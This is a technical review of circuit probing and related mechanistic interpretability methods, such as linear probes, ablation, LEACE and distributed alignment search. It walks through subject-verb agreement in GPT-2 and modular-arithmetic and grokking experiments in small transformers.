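# Circuit probing beyond toy arithmetic: what it can and cannot show about large language models

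## What do probes and circuits measure, and when is a task opaque?

Circuit probing is a method for testing whether a neural network computes a particular quantity on the way to its answer, and locating the small part of the network that computes it. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick introduced it in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), with experiments on small models trained on arithmetic and on two sizes of GPT-2, an early large language model. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. It combines two older tools, probes and circuits. A probe is a classifier that reads information out of a network's activations, the numbers the network produces internally while processing an input. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that researchers claim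 does a given job. Probes and circuits measure different things, and how much either can establish depends on how much researchers already know about the task.

### Inside a transformer

These networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. Given "the keys to the cabinet", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. It makes that prediction from the vector at the last position, the one for "cabinet".

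The vector grows by addition. Each layer holds an attention block and an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix), and each block reads the running vector and adds its own output to it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the sum. If $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $k$, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

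$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token itself. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step between blocks.) Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can take one of them out, let the rest of the model run, and look at what changes.

An MLP block works on each position separately, while an attention block carries information from one position to another. The word at the last position, "cabinet", is singular, so information that the subject is plural can reach that position only through attention, either directly from "keys" or through the words in between.

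Researchers analyze these blocks in units of two sizes. A component is a whole attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention block) or a whole MLP block. A neuron, the unit Lepori and colleagues use, is much smaller. It is a single coordinate or weight column inside a block. Barez and colleagues describe many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts rather than to a single one such as "plural subject".

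An intermediate variable is a quantity that a model may compute on the way from input to output. One example is the grammatical number of the subject, which is either singular or plural. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "the keys to the cabinet is", so a model that reliably gets such sentences right must use the number of "keys" in some form.

### Decodable is not the same as used

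To look for that variable with a probe, a researcher runs many sentences through the frozen model, records the activations at one layer and position, labels each sentence singular or plural, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether any later block uses it.

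Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that probes can read subject number from a network even when number is useless for the task it was trained on. They trained sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a vector, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence had a singular subject, so number could not help with the task. Probes still read subject number from the resulting vectors with 76 to 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 77 to 82%, for encoders trained on an equal amount of unrestricted data.

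Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, probe accuracy fell to between 67 and 71%, still well above chance. These encoders were older and simpler than transformers, so the percentages may not carry over, but the logic does. Although training gave the encoders no reason to store grammatical number, they could retain it because training gave them no strong reason to discard it.

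An older worry was that a flexible enough probe might learn the labels on its own, with little help from the model's representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this by also training the probe on random labels, with each word in the vocabulary keeping the same label wherever it appears. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising, so a trustworthy probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. On ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the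 other's was 4.5.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot itself hold the information needed for random labels, after a probe that looked selective on other tests also did well on the control. Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, reports selectivity for probes on models with seven and eight billion parameters. But a control task only helps to separate what the probe has learned from what the representation contains, so even a perfectly selective probe could be reading something that the model never uses.

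### Taking information out, and swapping it

Testing for use means changing the activations and watching the output. The simplest change is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. A close relative removes a direction instead of a unit. Given a probe with weight vector $w$, one replaces each activation $h$ by

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

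which deletes whatever that probe was reading. One then fits a new probe and repeats the step until no linear probe can recover the variable.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) applied this erasure to BERT, a twelve-layer transformer that fills in missing words, on keys-and-cabinet sentences. Linear probes could read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. Erasing it at the subject made BERT worse at choosing the verb form, but only up to layer 8. In later layers the number was just as decodable at the noun, but erasing it did no harm, presumably because the information had already reached the verb's position.

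The erased direction mattered as well as the layer. BERT encodes grammatical number differently for nouns and verbs, and when Lasri and colleagues erased at the noun the directions that probes had learned from verbs, subject-verb agreement did not get worse. They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it, and spurious if a probe can decode it but the model does not rely on it. In their account, an encoding must be decodable for the model to use it, but being decodable does not guarantee that the model does.

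Ablation also has weaknesses. If performance holds up, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. Performance may also collapse because the intervention damaged something besides the variable of interest, which can happen when neurons are polysemantic.

Resampling replaces a unit's activation with its value on another input, instead of deleting it. This is a more specific test than ablation because the hypothesis predicts a particular change, not only that something will get worse. For example, one can save the activation while the model processes "the key to the cabinet" and insert it while the model processes "the keys to the cabinet". If the unit carries the grammatical number that the model uses, the model's preference should move from "are" towards "is".

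Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran this kind of swap along the directions that probes find. The variable was a person's birth year, and they prompted the language model Llama-2-7B to complete sentences of the form "so-and-so was born in 19". They replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with a second person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match the second person's. They compared an ordinary least-squares probe, a ridge probe (the same regression with a penalty on large weights) and a direction optimised for the swap itself.

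| Direction | Error in reading birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Optimised for the swap | 0.689 | 6.4 |

Lower is better in both columns, but the probes rank in opposite order in the two. The probe that read birth year best had a swap error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The reading errors call for some caution because Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the probes on the same 8,000 prompts, which makes the unpenalised probe look better than it should. The swap result doesn't depend on the comparison of reading errors.

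They also explain why it happens. Break the activations into their principal directions, the uncorrelated axes along which they vary. The weight that the regression puts on one such direction is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of samples and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. With no penalty, a direction along which the activations barely move has a tiny denominator, so even a small accidental covariance earns it a large weight. The probe then leans on faint directions that the model may ignore. A penalty stops the denominator from shrinking to nothing. It does not guarantee that the probe will land on a direction the model uses, and the authors are explicit about that.

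### From probes to circuits

While a probe's direction is a claim about where information is located, a circuit is a claim about which parts of the network perform a computation. Barez and colleagues define a circuit broadly as a part of the network's computational graph, made up of some of its units and the connections that carry information between them. In the keys example, the circuit might include an attention head that moves the subject's grammatical number to another position, and neurons in a later block that turn it into a preference for "are".

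In practice, Lepori and colleagues use "circuit" more narrowly, to mean a set of neurons within a single attention or MLP block, because they search one block at a time. Circuit probing learns which neurons to keep so that the block's remaining output groups by the variable's value, then ablates those neurons to see whether the model's behaviour changes. A success would identify one step in how the model handles grammatical number, but not the full route from "keys" to "are".

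### Three grades of opacity

These tests all start from a hypothesis about what the model computes, and tasks differ in how much of that hypothesis anyone can write down. A complete hypothesis is a causal graph, which specifies the variables a computation uses and how they combine to give the output.

Known-graph tasks are those for which researchers can write the whole graph. For example, Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer model to compute $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). Because $a^2 - b^2$ equals $(a+b)(a-b)$, a model could do this in at least two ways. It could square the inputs and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference. Each route has its own intermediate variables, and researchers can calculate their values for every possible input. They can also predict exactly how the answer should change when they replace a variable's value with its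 value from another input. If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 3, the answer is 16. If they replace $a^2$ with its value from an input where $a$ is 7 and $b$ is still 3, a model on the first route must answer 40. If they instead replace $a+b$ with its value from that same input, a model on the second route must answer 20.

A known graph also lets researchers test for variables that the model should not use. A related task, $a^2 + b$ modulo 113, does not require $b^2$, yet linear probes decode $b^2$ from the model's activations with 100% accuracy, because knowing $b$ is enough to determine $b^2$. Researchers could recognise that this score was misleading because they knew which variables the task required.

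Subject-verb agreement is a known-variable task. Anyone who knows English can label the subject of "the keys to the cabinet" as plural, and the variable has to matter because it constrains the verb. But nobody can write down the full causal graph for predicting the next word of English text, which depends on meaning, style, topic and an open-ended list of other factors. If a researcher swaps in the number from a singular sentence, "is" should become more likely relative to "are", but the hypothesis doesn't specify by how much, or what should happen to the thousands of other possible next words. The human label also may not match the variable the model uses. In "the keys to the cabinet", the subject is also the first noun, so a model that tracked the number of the first noun would pass the same test.

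In a hidden-value task, researchers lack even the labels for the value they want to measure. The standard example is whether a model believes what it says. Researchers can check whether a statement is true, and they know whether they told the model to lie, but neither is the model's belief. They therefore can't train a probe directly on belief or score one against it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), for instance, studied a truth probe in a model instructed to answer falsely, where the labels come from the facts and the instructions.

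From here on, "opaque task" means any known-variable or hidden-value task, though the label is not standard in the field. Lepori and colleagues made a single distinction, between toy tasks, for which researchers can specify a full causal graph, and practical tasks, for which they cannot. They suggested that circuit probing could extend to practical tasks because it needs a hypothesis about only one variable. The central question is which evidence available for a known-graph task is lost when researchers know only one variable, and what further evidence is lost when they do not know even that variable's true value.

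## How does circuit probing work?

To use circuit probing, a researcher first chooses a variable, a block and a token position. To study subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, Lepori and colleagues chose the subject's grammatical number as the variable and the last word before the verb, where the model predicts the verb, as the position. They then searched the attention and MLP blocks one at a time. The researcher needs inputs labelled with the variable's value, but no hypothesis about what the model does with that value afterwards. For GPT-2, Lepori and colleagues used 2,000 sentence openings for searching and 1,000 for testing. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) presents an unrelated method for predicting which layers of a model are worth running twice.

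### The mask

The search learns a mask without changing the model's weights. The mask is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each neuron in the block. A neuron here is a column of one of the block's weight matrices, and a zero switches off the whole column. The attention block in the one-layer arithmetic models has 512 such columns, so there are $2^{512}$ possible masks, too many to try one by one.

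At each training step, a batch of inputs runs through the earlier layers and then the masked block. The search uses only the vector that the masked block would add to the residual stream at the chosen position. If some of the block's neurons compute grammatical number, this vector should depend on little besides number when the mask switches off the others. "The keys to the cabinet" and "the authors behind the assistant" should give vectors that point in roughly the same direction, and "the key to the cabinets" should give one that points in a different direction. The search therefore needs a score for how well a mask groups the outputs by label.

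### Scoring a mask

The score is the soft nearest neighbour loss, in a form close to the one that Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, defined. Imagine picking a random neighbour for each example in the batch, with closer examples more likely to come up. The loss is low when the neighbour usually has the same label. For a batch of $b$ examples with vectors $v_i$ and labels $y_i$,

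$$L = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert v_i - v_k\rVert^2/T}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of picking a neighbour from the same class, and $T$ controls how strongly the nearest examples dominate. Lepori and colleagues compare directions instead of distances. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The probability becomes

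$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{\cos(v_i, v_j)}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\cos(v_i, v_k)}}.$$

In a batch of four sentences, two with singular subjects and two with plural ones, each vector has one neighbour with its own label and two with the other label. If all the cosine similarities are 0, the same-class share is $1/(1+2) = 1/3$, the same as picking a neighbour at random. If the similarities are 1 within each class and −1 between the classes, the share is $e/(e + 2/e) \approx 0.79$. The loss falls from 1.10 to 0.24, the lowest value possible for this batch.

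The formula that Lepori and colleagues print has "cosine_dist" in the exponent, where this one has the similarity. Read literally, with distance as one minus similarity, their formula gives the perfectly grouped vectors a share of $1/(1+2e^2) \approx 0.06$. That is worse than no grouping at all, and training would drive vectors of the same class apart. They describe the opposite aim in words, so they must mean similarity. That reading also fits the original loss of Frosst and colleagues. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos(v_i, v_j)$, so the version with similarities is exactly that loss with $T = 2$.

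The printed formula also lacks the logarithm. This matters less, because the loss falls as the classes separate with or without it. The logarithm gives more weight to examples whose neighbours mostly belong to other classes, so the two versions could produce somewhat different masks.

The loss means little by itself because it depends on how many values the variable can take. For example, the square of a number modulo 113 can take 57 values. With the batch size of 500 that Lepori and colleagues used, the same calculation gives a share of about 0.02 with no grouping and only about 0.05 with perfect, evenly spread clusters.

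The full objective adds a penalty for every neuron the mask keeps:

$$\min_m \; L(m) + \lambda \sum_n m_n.$$

This is an L0 penalty, which counts the units left on. It discourages the search from keeping neurons that don't help with the grouping, and if no neurons help, it can empty the mask. But the penalty is weak. Lepori and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^{-6}$ for the one-layer models, and to $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-8}$ for GPT-2 Small and Medium. The attention block of a one-layer model has about 65,000 weights, so even if the penalty counted each weight separately, keeping the entire block would add less than 0.07 to the loss. In the four-sentence example, good grouping lowered the loss by 0.86. A penalty this small can remove neurons that don't help, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit that could do the grouping.

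### From a soft mask to a hard one

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, and a switch that is either on or off has no positions in between. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, found a way around this for pruning, the practice of shrinking networks by deleting weights. They gave each unit an ordinary number $s$ and set its mask value to

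$$m = \sigma(\beta s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve climbs from one to the other. While $\beta$ is small the mask is soft, and the search can try out a neuron at partial strength. As $\beta$ grows, the mask values move towards 0 or 1.

Lepori and colleagues start every $s$ at 0, so every neuron begins at half strength, and raise $\beta$ exponentially to 200 over 90 passes through the training data (epochs). Suppose a neuron's $s$ has settled at 0.05. At $\beta = 1$ its mask value is 0.51, barely above the initial 0.5. Halfway through the schedule, when $\beta$ is about 14, the same $s$ gives 0.67, and at $\beta = 200$ it gives 0.99995. For a neuron with $s = -0.05$, the mask value falls toward 0 by the same amounts. When training ends, a hard step replaces the curve, keeping neurons with positive $s$ and removing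 those with negative $s$.

Savarese and colleagues trained the network's weights together with the mask. Circuit probing keeps the weights frozen because it aims to find structure the model already has, and training the weights could create new structure. Freezing them reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since deleting parts of a network can also change what it does.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, show that a masked network can do well at a task the full network does badly. They trained a small transformer to translate English sentences in which phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects, then tested it on sentences in which such phrases described indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat"). The full model got 47.0% of the new sentences right. They then trained a mask on sentences of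 the new kind, without changing the weights, and the part of the model that the mask kept got 91.4% of held-out ones right. They optimized the mask for performance on the whole task, which circuit probing does not do, so the result applies to circuit probing only by inference.

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) similarly worry that a search that switches units off might learn a new solution instead of uncovering the model's own. In their method, a removed unit gets its activation from a contrasting input, so the remaining circuit has to produce the right answer despite misleading information. Circuit probing has no such safeguard during the search and relies on two tests afterwards.

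### Decoding and ablation

The decoding test checks whether the grouping holds on new inputs. Lepori and colleagues pick one training example at random for each value of the variable and store the circuit's output for it. They then run the circuit on each new input and give that input the label of the nearest stored vector. For grammatical number, this 1-nearest-neighbour classifier has just two stored vectors.

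The test is deliberately hard to pass. An ordinary probe can learn to pick out a faint signal from a vector full of other information, but this classifier learns nothing, so the mask must already have separated the classes. The test also catches a failure that the original loss allows. Frosst and colleagues point out that their loss can be low when a class forms several separate clusters, but a single stored vector would represent only one of them. The test is somewhat noisy, since its result may depend on which examples are drawn at random.

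Good decoding shows that part of the block produces an output that varies with the variable, but not that later blocks use that output. To test whether they do, Lepori and colleagues ablate the circuit by inverting the mask, which turns the circuit's neurons off and the rest of the block back on. They then run the whole model and check how its answers change, for instance whether "are" still scores higher than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". In GPT-2, they also remove five random sets of neurons from outside the circuit, each the same size as the circuit, to check whether removing that many neurons from the block would do the same damage.

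The ablation is meant to show how the model would behave if this block didn't compute the variable. That interpretation depends on the strong assumption that the circuit computes nothing else. If the circuit for grammatical number also helps track the sentence's topic, removing it damages both, so a drop in performance can't be attributed to grammatical number alone.

Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely to be completely true, because neurons are typically polysemantic. They think the problem is manageable because the L0 penalty favours small circuits and because earlier work on image networks suggested that sparse circuits may be surprisingly specialised. The first reason is rather weak, since the penalty is so small and the circuits found for $a^2$ and $-b^2$ each held over half of the parameters. Random removal is a better safeguard, but only against general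 fragility. Removing a circuit that computes both grammatical number and something else important would still do more damage than removing a random set of the same size.

Both tests are needed. If a circuit fails the decoding test, researchers can't predict what removing it should do, and in one arithmetic task, removing a circuit that had failed still ruined the model's performance. If a circuit passes the decoding test but removing it does no harm, the model may not use its output, or another block may supply the same information.

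Neither test can set the variable to a different value. Several circuits may contribute to the single vector that a block adds to the residual stream, and Lepori and colleagues say nobody yet knows how those contributions combine. They can remove the information that "keys" is plural, but they can't replace it with "singular" and check whether the model then prefers "is".

### What the rival methods need and return

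Lepori and colleagues compared circuit probing with several older methods. The simplest, linear and nonlinear probes, need the same labels but leave the model intact and return only an accuracy. They also trained a linear probe with a loss like circuit probing's, to check whether the loss explained the method's success. This probe did poorly, so the masking evidently matters too.

The method most similar to circuit probing is subnetwork probing. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021), it learns a mask over a frozen model's weights, together with a small classifier that reads the variable from the masked model's output. Cao and colleagues found that it was more accurate than a probe with one hidden layer, whatever complexity they allowed each method. On two of their tasks, it also did much worse than that probe on models with random weights, which suggests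 that the mask has less capacity to learn a task by itself. Circuit probing drops the trained classifier, limits the mask to one block and adds the ablation.

Amnesic probing works on activations instead of neurons. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erases a property from a model's representation and tests whether the model's behaviour changes, much as Lasri and colleagues did with number in BERT. Lepori and colleagues did the erasure with *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which computes the edit directly from labelled data instead of fitting one probe after another. Kumon and Yanaka explain that after the edit, no linear classifier can predict the label better than one that always gives the same answer. Among edits of its kind, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026),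 once the activations are rescaled to vary equally in every direction, LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-valued variable.

The drawback is that erasing the direction may remove other information along with the variable. The method also doesn't identify which neurons produced the erased information.

Counterfactual embeddings change the variable's value instead of erasing it. Researchers train a probe, freeze it, and use gradient descent to adjust an activation until the probe's output changes from "plural" to "singular". They then put the edited activation back into the model. In *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021), edits made with one kind of syntax probe shifted a language model's predictions in the expected direction, but edits made with another kind had no consistent effect. A weakness of the method is that the edit only has to change the probe's output.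 In the arithmetic models, Lepori and colleagues found that edits usually did this without making the model produce the answer that the new value called for.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes distributed alignment search (DAS), which also changes the value but learns from the model's own output. DAS rotates an activation into new coordinates, replaces some of them with their values from a second input, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the model's answers after the swap match those of a hypothesised algorithm after the same swap. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the rate at which the two agree. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) presents Boundless DAS, which replaces the remaining trial-and-error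 steps of the search with learned parameters.

This is the strictest test of the group because the hypothesis has to predict the right new answer, so a swap that merely disrupts the model will fail. But the researcher must first know the right answer. The causal graph gives it for $a^2 - b^2$, but no one can write down a graph that gives the next word of an English sentence.

DAS can still be applied to a large model, though, if the task is narrow enough to specify, because the graph does not have to describe everything the model can do. Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on a simple numerical problem for which they could write out candidate algorithms. They found that the model used two true-or-false variables.

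| Method | What the researcher must supply | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or nonlinear probe | Labels for one variable | Decoding accuracy |
| Subnetwork probing | Labels for one variable | Decoding accuracy and a mask over the model |
| Amnesic probing with LEACE | Labels for one variable | Change in behaviour after erasure |
| Counterfactual embeddings | A trained probe and the expected new output | Whether the edit produces that output |
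| Boundless DAS | A full causal graph for the task | The location of a variable and the success rate of swaps |
| Circuit probing | Labels for one variable | Decoding accuracy, neurons in one block, and change in behaviour after their removal |

Circuit probing thus requires no more than a probe does, and it provides both a location and a causal test. Unlike DAS, it does not predict the exact answer that should follow from an intervention.

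### How much computation it takes

Circuit probing computes its loss at the output of the block it is searching, so training the mask requires gradients through that block only, and the later layers don't need to run. The earlier layers have no mask and their weights never change, so a researcher can compute their activations for each sentence once, store them, and reuse them in every epoch.

As a rough estimate for a large model, take a hypothetical one with 80 layers (160 blocks) and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. Storing one block's activations for 2,000 inputs of ten tokens each would take about 330 megabytes at two bytes per number. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, 90 epochs of training on one block take as much as 270 forward passes of the whole dataset through it. Searching all 160 blocks then takes about as much compute as running the whole model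 on 5.4 million tokens. The ablations take additional compute and, unlike the training, need the full model, but only for forward passes on the test sentences.

Searches that need more computation than circuit probing already run on models much larger than GPT-2. Haider and colleagues train masks for a whole network at once and measure the loss at its final output, so their gradients must pass through every layer. They still ran the search on Llama 3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, using a single GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory.

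Compute is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to using circuit probing on large models. This is an inference from the algorithm, not a measurement, and a larger model might need more examples or longer training than GPT-2 did. Some engineering is also needed, because the documentation for NeuroSurgeon, the package in which Lepori and colleagues implemented the method, lists GPT-2, BERT and several other older architectures as supported, but not Llama.

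## Why are the results on small arithmetic tasks clean?

Before applying circuit probing to GPT-2, Lepori and colleagues tried it on three arithmetic tasks. For each task, they trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and a 128-dimensional residual stream. The model received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn from examples alone how 5 relates to 4. A one-layer model has only two blocks to search, and it gives its answer at the last token of the input.

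### Two routes to a difference of squares

One task was $a^2-b^2$ modulo 113, which a model can compute either by subtracting the squares or by multiplying $a+b$ by $a-b$. Since $a$ and $b$ each run from 0 to 112, there are 12,769 possible inputs. Lepori and colleagues trained the model on 60% of them, and it then answered the rest correctly. They searched both blocks for all four candidate variables, with these results for the attention block:

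| Test | $a^2$ | $-b^2$ | $a+b$ | $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy, circuit probing | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Decoding accuracy, linear probe | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful swaps, Boundless DAS | 98% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of the block's parameters in the circuit | 53.3% | 53.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Model accuracy without the circuit | 0.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Model accuracy after LEACE erasure | 1.8% | 1.8% | 35.3% | 35.2% |

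The search found circuits for both squares, and it switched off every neuron when the labels were $a+b$ or $a-b$. This suggests that the model subtracts squares. (The two scores of 100% for accuracy without the circuit are not evidence of anything, since removing an empty circuit leaves the model as it was.)

The swaps are the most convincing result in the table. Boundless DAS replaced $a^2$ with its value from another input, and 98% of the time the model gave exactly the number the subtraction route predicts. There are 113 possible answers, so an intervention that only scrambled the model would produce that number about 1% of the time. After the MLP block, the same swaps succeeded only 2% of the time. It therefore seems that the attention block computes the squares and the MLP block turns them into an answer.

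The other two comparisons deserve less weight. The linear probe could have scored well on $a^2$ even if the model had not computed it. Erasing $a+b$ with LEACE cut accuracy to 35%, although the linear probe had not detected $a+b$. Lepori and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt LEACE when linear probes do poorly.

They also tested the model without looking inside it. They trained the finished model further on $a^2$ alone, and separately on $a+b$ alone, and compared it with untrained models learning the same tasks. It learned $a^2$ faster than an untrained model, and $a+b$ more slowly. A model that already computes squares should show this pattern, and no flaw in a probe or a mask could have produced it.

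### A model with two jobs

Another model learned two tasks at once. Each input contained a symbol for the task and three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The answer to Task 1 depended on $a$ modulo 29 and $b$ modulo 31, and the answer to Task 2 depended on $a$ modulo 29 and $c$ modulo 23. The tasks shared the variable $a$ modulo 29, and each also had a variable of its own, which Lepori and colleagues call its free variable.

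Circuit probing and linear probes generally found the two variables each task uses and not the unused one. Nonlinear probes found the unused one too. Swaps with Boundless DAS succeeded 93 to 94% of the time for the variables in use. Lepori and colleagues then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on both tasks, to test whether the model computes the shared variable once for both tasks and keeps the free variables separate.

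| Circuit removed | Accuracy on Task 1 | Accuracy on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variable, found on Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Shared variable, found on Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Free variable of Task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Free variable of Task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

Removing the shared circuit ruined performance on both tasks, whichever task was used to find it. That fits a model that computes $a$ modulo 29 in one place and uses the result for both tasks. Removing a free circuit ruined performance on its own task and left the model partly able to do the other.

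The separation was only partial, though. Task 1 doesn't depend on $c$, yet its accuracy fell to 48% without the circuit for $c$. Even this much separation depended on which neurons were removed. An attention block has one weight matrix that produces its queries, keys and values and another that produces its output. The two free circuits were mostly distinct in the first matrix but overlapped almost completely in the second, so Lepori and colleagues removed neurons only from the first. This fairly tests whether any part of the block specialises, but the 28.1% and 48% figures don't measure the effect of removing the whole circuits.

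The older causal methods did not reveal even partial separation. Every erasure with LEACE pushed accuracy on both tasks below 5%. With counterfactual embeddings, editing the variable that a task ignores should have left the answer unchanged, but the model kept its original answer only about 2% of the time.

### A circuit that forms during training

The remaining experiment followed a circuit through training, on a task that the model groks. A model groks when it memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quite abruptly learns to handle those too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation.

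The best-known explanation of what happens during the long wait comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs, and worked out its algorithm from the weights. The model places each number on a circle, at an angle $wa$ with $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The attention and MLP blocks then combine the two inputs by a school identity,

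$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and its partner for the sine. Finally, the model gives every candidate answer $c$ a score built from $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

With only one circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which leaves little room for error. The model used five values of $k$ and added up the scores. A wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores much lower on another. The model's error rose significantly when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these five frequencies from the output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

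Once the researchers knew the frequencies, they could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how much the model relied on them. For the first 1,400 epochs, the model only memorised. From then until about epoch 9,400, its answers on the training examples increasingly depended on the five frequencies, while its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy improved suddenly well after the generalising circuit had formed, as weight decay (a pressure during training towards smaller weights) removed the memorised answers.

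Barez and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated measures of this kind most completely in grokking. They also note that researchers typically derive such measures by working backwards from the finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues had to understand the whole algorithm first. Lepori and colleagues wanted to see the same gradual growth with a hypothesis about only one variable, so they trained a model on a third of the possible inputs for $a^2+b$ modulo 113 and searched for $a^2$ at successive stages of training.

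Decoding accuracy for $a^2$ rose steadily and passed 90% before epoch 10,000. The model's accuracy on new inputs climbed slowly until about then and became nearly perfect only by epoch 17,500. Boundless DAS also showed $a^2$ becoming more important to the model's answers as training went on. Linear and nonlinear probes, by contrast, could decode $a^2$ almost from the start.

Lepori and colleagues also searched for $b^2$, which the task doesn't require but ordinary probes decode with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

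That figure comes from the decoding test. Modulo 113, the numbers 2 and 111 have the same square, 4, because 111 is equivalent to −2. Every number except 0 has a partner like this, so the 113 numbers have only 57 different squares. The test stores one example for each square, and the example for 4 contains either 2 or 111. Suppose it contains 2, and the circuit's output identifies $b$ but is no more similar for 2 and 111 than for any other two numbers. New inputs with 2 will then match the stored example, while those with 111 will be no closer to it than to the other examples and will almost always get a wrong label. The stored examples cover 57 of the 113 numbers, so the score is about 50%.

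A circuit scores 50% by passing on $b$ itself, which the model needs anyway in order to add it. A circuit that carried no information about $b$ would score below 2%. A linear probe reaches 100% on the same information because it can learn from many examples that 2 and 111 both count as 4. This also explains why LEACE failed here. LEACE indicated that the model relied on $b^2$ throughout training, though less by the end, but erasing everything from which a linear probe could read $b^2$ also destroys much of the information about $b$.

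### What makes the answers checkable

The results are clean in large part because researchers can list every input. Lepori and colleagues covered all 12,769 cases of $a^2-b^2$ between their training and test sets, so they could not have missed a group of inputs that the model handles differently. No English test set comes close to covering every possible input.

Researchers could also label the rival algorithm's variables exactly and use them as negative controls. The 99% score for $a^2$ is credible because the scores were 1% for $a+b$ and $a-b$, and 54.9% for $b^2$. A method that reported finding every variable would have scored high on those too. It is easy to invent a negative control for a language task, but hard to be sure that the model doesn't use it, because a model predicting English text might have some use for almost any property of a sentence.

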